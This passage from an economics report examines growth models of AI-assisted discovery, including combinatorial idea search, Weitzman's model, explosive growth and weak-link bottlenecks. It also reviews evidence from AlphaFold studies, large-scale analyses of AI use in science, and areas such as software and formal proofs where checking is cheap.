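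AI could keep improving. Trammell and Korinek observe that if β keeps growing, the effect is like having a growing number of researchers. If β rose by 1% a year in the same example, long-run growth would be 4% instead of 2%. Or the economy could keep growing at 2% with no increase in the number of researchers.

What happens to research productivity follows from these equations, although the derivation here is not in the 2018 paper. With λ = 1 and θ = 0, growth per researcher is

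research productivity = β · ln(2) / A^(1−φ)

In the long run A grows at the rate n/(1−φ), so A^(1−φ) grows at the rate n and research productivity falls at the same rate, whatever the value of φ. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 eventually gives 25% more growth from the same number of researchers, offsetting about 22 years of decline at 1% a year, but the decline then continues at that rate. Better access to knowledge can thus raise long-run growth permanently without ending the fall in research productivity. A β that keeps rising could end the fall, but only if the number of researchers stopped growing.

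### The same improvement in Weitzman's model

Better search has a more lasting effect in Weitzman's model, where one permanent increase in π′(0), the number of successes per unit of research spending, raises the long-run growth rate. Doubling π′(0) multiplies growth by 1.6 if the shares of income that go to research and saving are fixed, and by more in Tsur and Zemel's version, where those shares can adjust. In their version, the doubling would raise the return on capital in the earlier example from 6% to about 9.5% and growth from 2% to almost 3.8%.

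This contrast between π′(0) and β also comes from this report's comparison of the models' equations. Doubling either one doubles the discoveries from the same research effort, but only one changes long-run growth. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a related difference, which is that the economy runs short of money to explore combinations in Weitzman's model, while in the 2018 model it runs short of "cognitive resources".

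In Weitzman's model, research depends on money, which grows with output. Once knowledge, capital and output have all doubled, the economy makes twice as many new ideas a year, so the growth rate stays the same. In the long run, his model therefore behaves as if φ = 1. Research in the 2018 model depends instead on people's time. Doubling the knowledge stock does not add researchers, and with φ = 0.5 each one makes only about 1.4 times as many discoveries as before, so any boost to the growth rate from a higher β wears off as knowledge accumulates.

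The evidence favours the less optimistic result. In Weitzman's model, the proportionality that gives a one-off improvement a lasting effect also keeps research productivity constant, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen.

### Explosive growth

The results for the 2018 model change completely if θ does not fade. Dividing the knowledge production function by A gives the growth rate:

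growth rate of knowledge = β · R^λ · (Z^θ − 1) / (θA)

(The printed version of this equation has an extra factor of ln(2), which does not follow from the production function.) The table shows the growth rate for φ = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, in units of βR^λ.

| Knowledge stock | Usable ideas | Growth rate if θ = 0 | Growth rate if θ stays at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
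| 400 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.075 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 0.017 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.007 | 1.0 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0.003 | 262 |

If βR^λ is set so that the economy with θ = 0 starts at 2% growth, the last column becomes 2.9%, 2.2%, 2.7%, 30% and about 7,600%. At first the knowledge stock grows faster than the number of discoveries, so the growth rate falls, reaching its lowest point at about 530 ideas. After that, the exponential increase in combinations makes discoveries grow faster than the stock, and growth accelerates without limit. Research productivity rises too, so in this case AI ends the decline.

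Agrawal and colleagues present this as a possible route to an "economic singularity", the economist William Nordhaus's term for a sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration of growth driven by computing and AI. Nordhaus considered a singularity highly unlikely because the products of the fast-improving computer sector would have to replace much of what the rest of the economy makes. A singularity driven by a change in how people make discoveries across many fields would not require this replacement.

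They nevertheless rule out an explosion in their main results by assuming that θ fades to zero, which they do not derive from anything else in the model. They make this assumption partly to avoid unbounded growth, which they say would break any reasonable growth model. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* defends the assumption with arithmetic. 266 ideas have about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The US patent office has more than 150,000 detailed technology classes, and the number of ways to combine them has over 45,000 digits.

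By these numbers, no AI could examine every combination, but explosive growth does not require that. With 10,000 ideas and θ = 0.1, each researcher in the table makes about 10,000β discoveries out of roughly 10^30 combinations. Discoveries only have to keep growing with the tenth root of the number of combinations. To show that growth cannot explode, we would need a reason why even this becomes impossible.

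The long-run result in the 2018 paper needs a stronger assumption than the one it states, because θ must approach zero fast enough. Z^θ equals 2^(θ·A^φ), so it depends on θ multiplied by the number of usable ideas, A^φ, and this product can rise while θ falls. Suppose φ = 0.5 and θ = 1/A^0.25. As the knowledge stock grows from 100 ideas to a million, θ drops from 0.32 to 0.03, but the growth rate rises from 0.25 to about 100,000 in the units of the table.

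Trammell and Korinek instead infer θ from the growth record. They argue that a lasting positive θ would cause an explosion, so if the model is roughly right, θ is presumably zero today. This conclusion does not quite follow, because growth first falls even when θ is positive. It reaches its lowest point at about 530 ideas if θ is 0.1, and at about 53,000 if θ is 0.01. An economy could therefore have falling research productivity for a very long time and still be on its way to an explosion. A negative φ would be stronger evidence against an explosion, since researchers would then have fewer usable ideas to combine as the knowledge stock grew.

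Economists disagree about whether AI in research could make growth explode. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites two models. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks that are hard to improve hold growth back. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both models are about automating research tasks, not searching through combinations of ideas.

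The 2018 model has no such bottleneck. With 40,000 ideas and θ = 0.1, each researcher makes about 10 million β discoveries per period, and testing them requires no resources. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl later divided research into several stages, some of which benefit from AI much more than others.

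## From finding candidates to testing them: models and evidence since 2019

In the 2018 model, a discovery is complete as soon as a researcher finds the right combination. In practice, a chemist who finds a promising molecule still has to make it and put it through years of trials. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl began to include this work in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation* (2019), which divides innovation into several stages of search. In their later models, every test also costs money, which brings back Weitzman's processing limit even though candidates are plentiful.

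### Ranking candidates for expensive tests

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also changed what the AI searches. They now thought combining ideas, as in the 2018 model, might suit an AI with humanlike general intelligence. But the AI tools scientists were using mostly searched fixed sets of designs, such as all the molecules that can be built from a given list of parts.

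In the new model, an AI or a human expert estimates each design's chance of success. The researcher tests the designs from most to least promising and stops at the first success, or once the next design's chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of a test.

If a working drug is worth $100 million and a test costs $5 million, only designs with at least a 5% chance of working are worth testing.

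| | Ranking by intuition | Ranking by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of the designs worth testing | 10%, 8%, 6%, 5% | 40%, 20%, 10% |
| Chance that the search succeeds | 26% | 57% |
| Average number of tests | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Expected profit | $8.5 million | $46.4 million |

In this example AI reduces testing, but it can also increase it. If chemists could only estimate that every design had a 1% chance of working, they would test none of them. If an AI picked out ten designs with a 10% chance each, up to ten tests would be worthwhile.

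Stopping at the first success saves money only if researchers test one design at a time. When each test takes years, they may prefer to pay for several tests at once. Faster tests make it practical to test designs one by one, so that each result can improve the next prediction. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect good predictions and fast tests to be most valuable when combined. They warn that research could get stuck with slow, parallel tests because switching requires reorganizing the whole process. One solution is a "self-driving" laboratory, where an AI chooses the experiment, a robot carries it out and the result updates the AI.

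### Four stages multiplied together

In *AI in Science*, published in March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues write research productivity as a product of four factors:

research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × testing

The questions factor is the chance that a team comes up with a research question in a given period. The ideas factor measures how easily the team finds a workable idea among combinations of existing ones. The designs factor is the chance that a test succeeds, which depends on how good the proposed designs are. The testing factor is the number of tests one scientist can carry out in a period.

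The examples below come from that paper and from a talk by one of its authors, Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*.

| Stage | Drugs | Computer chips | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which disease or protein to target | What performance to aim for | Which unproved conjecture to work on |
| Ideas | How the drug should act | Which architecture to use | An idea for the proof |
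| Designs | Which molecule to try | Where to place and connect the transistors | The structure of the proof |
| Testing | Clinical trials | Trial production and reliability tests | Checking the proof |

Agrawal and colleagues think AI has helped most at the design stage. This stage often has three features that suit current AI: too many possibilities to try them all, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data to learn from. They expect human judgment to remain essential elsewhere, at least for the next decade or so.

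The 2026 model gives a more optimistic result for long-run growth than the 2018 model. It returns to Romer's assumption that new ideas are proportional to the knowledge stock, so a one-off improvement at any stage raises the growth rate permanently. But this result depends on treating a team's chance of finding an idea as proportional to the knowledge stock, an approximation that fails as the stock grows because a chance cannot exceed 100%. In the exact formula, 1 − e^(−βA), where β is the ideas factor and A is the knowledge stock, the chance levels off as A grows. Each scientist then adds a constant number of ideas a year, which is a shrinking percentage of the stock. The model therefore gives no new reason to expect a one-off improvement to raise the growth rate permanently.

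### Does one slow stage limit the total?

Agrawal and colleagues warn that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process. But when the stages are multiplied together, a tenfold gain at one stage raises the total tenfold, however weak the other stages are. The total has a ceiling only if more of one stage cannot make up for too little of another.

Suppose a team spends 20% of its time on design, and every discovery has to go through all the stages. If AI makes design ten times faster, a discovery takes 82% as long as before and output rises by 22%. Even if AI makes design instant, output rises by only 25%.

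However, AI can make designs better as well as faster to produce. Better designs also save testing time, because fewer fail. Suppose testing takes 60% of the team's time, and AI makes design instant and cuts the number of tests per success to a tenth. A discovery then takes 26% as long as before, and output nearly quadruples. Multiplication is correct for these two stages, because successes per scientist equal successes per test times tests per scientist. Once every test succeeds, only faster testing helps.

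Economists call models with such ceilings "weak link" models, because the tasks that improve most slowly determine the total. An early example appears in a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarize it, AI that generates ideas could in principle produce unlimited growth, but the parts of the economy that are hard to improve limit it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), whose results Agrawal and colleagues report, quantify this argument. In their model, automation eventually accelerates growth, but output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. This adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in the first two decades and 0.7 in the next two. In another 2026 paper, Charles Jones calculates that automating all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of US output, would raise output by only 50%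 even if machines did the work infinitely well. As in the design example, the remaining two thirds of the work limits the gain, since 1 divided by two thirds is 1.5.

The 1.25 ceiling holds only while the other 80% of the work stays as it is. It would rise to 10 if AI took over 90% of the work, and to 100 at 99%. This also shows why the speed of automation matters in Davidson and colleagues' model, where growth can explode despite bottlenecks.

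If the share of research that AI cannot do halved every five years, the ceiling on research output would double every five years, or rise by about 15% a year. In Jones's growth formula, with φ at −2.1 and λ at 1, research effort growing at that rate would push knowledge growth towards 4.6% a year, which is fast but not explosive. Growth would explode in this example only if the halvings came closer and closer together, perhaps because new knowledge speeds up automation. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks, including physical experiments.

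Bazzichi and colleagues model how AI affects which ideas firms choose to combine. In their model, AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, but it also helps competitors replace each innovation sooner. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms may therefore first try more distant combinations and then return to closer, more incremental ones. Growth can still keep rising if innovations become frequent enough.

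### What AlphaFold changed

The best evidence on how a gain at one stage affects the others comes from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists had found about 130,000 this way since the 1970s. In July 2021 DeepMind released 365,000 predicted shapes, and a year later it had released more than 200 million.

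*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) and *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) study what biologists did after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein first counted the experimental structures that researchers deposited in a public archive between 2017 and early 2024. The number hardly changed, though it should have fallen if predictions had replaced experiments. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

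Researchers did use AlphaFold's predictions in their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers work out a protein's shape from the way it scatters X-rays, which is easier if they can start from a similar shape. Among proteins with no similar known structure, the share of experiments using this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. AlphaFold made the experiments easier, but there is no sign that it led to many more of them.

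Hill and Stein compared later research on two groups of proteins, about 547,000 in total. About 8% already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little new information about them. For the other 92%, it provided the first structure. After the release, the number of papers on the second group, excluding those that reported structures, rose by 16–25% relative to the first. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, puts the difference at more than 35% by 2024.

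This is good evidence that a lack of structures had held back research on these proteins. It does not show how much total research increased, because some scientists may have switched from one group of proteins to the other. The effect is tiny compared with the more than thousandfold increase in available structures. We should expect this if other stages limit total research, although many of the 200 million proteins may be of little interest.

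Hill and Stein also looked at published experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps towards a drug. In the three years after the release, these experiments did not shift towards proteins with newly available structures. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists first have to establish what those proteins do in disease. But the estimates are noisy, and companies keep many such experiments secret. It is also too early to look for an effect on approved drugs.

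Mohnen and Gans found more mixed results when they compared proteins for which AlphaFold made more or fewer confident predictions. Full coverage by confident predictions raised a protein's rate of experimental deposits by 41%. Follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%, but first structures did not increase. Researchers learned more about how known proteins change shape and bind to other molecules, but found fewer new kinds of shape.

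The 41% increase does not necessarily contradict Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat, because researchers could have moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. The two studies also measure different kinds of exploration. Papers on protein function spread to less-studied proteins, while experiments on structure stayed closer to known ones. Mohnen and Gans worry that if structural experiments stay close to known proteins, future AI systems will have little data on unfamiliar ones.

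### More papers, fewer topics

In the largest study of AI users in science, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. As Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Yet the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%. Research with AI moved towards areas with abundant data.

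Selection could explain much of the threefold difference. Scientists who adopt AI early may already have more ambition, money or collaborators. If they would have published twice as many papers as their colleagues anyway, AI would account for only a 1.5-fold increase. Selection may also affect the citation comparison, since AI users may work in larger or more fashionable fields. Castellacci and colleagues also cite Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), who studied 2.1 million preprints and found much smaller increases in output, from 24% to 89% depending on the field and the author's background.

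Even a real increase in papers may not bring an equal increase in knowledge. If scientists use AI to divide the same findings among more papers, research productivity does not change. The narrower range of topics may also leave later researchers with fewer different ideas to combine. But a 4.63% contraction is small, and selection may affect this figure too if fields with narrow topics and plenty of data adopted AI first.

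Paper counts also do not show whether laboratories can test the extra hypotheses AI generates. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from better predictions may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity.

One once-prominent study cannot settle the matter, because MIT has disavowed Aidan Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper on AI in materials research.

### Where checking is cheap

Materials research shows why cheap predictions do not always remove the need for expensive tests, since someone still has to make a candidate material and measure what it does. Agrawal and colleagues describe a project in which scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech ran 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to find materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics argued that the proposed materials would not bind the gas well enough. One of the project's scientists replied that it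 aimed to try out better techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively.

In software, by contrast, an AI can write a program, run it and correct it thousands of times without any physical testing. Oettl gives this as one reason AI has advanced so quickly in software. By his figures, testing a drug in clinical trials takes more than ten years and costs about $2 billion.

Mathematics has an even cleaner test, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that has solved competition-level problems. It writes its proofs in Lean, one such language, so mathematicians can know that a proof is correct without checking it themselves.

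Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Agrawal and colleagues leave the choice of questions to human judgment.

Easy checking also does not guarantee economic growth. A theorem or program raises output only when people use it. Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research rose while growth slowed, which suggests that this later step can be a bottleneck too.
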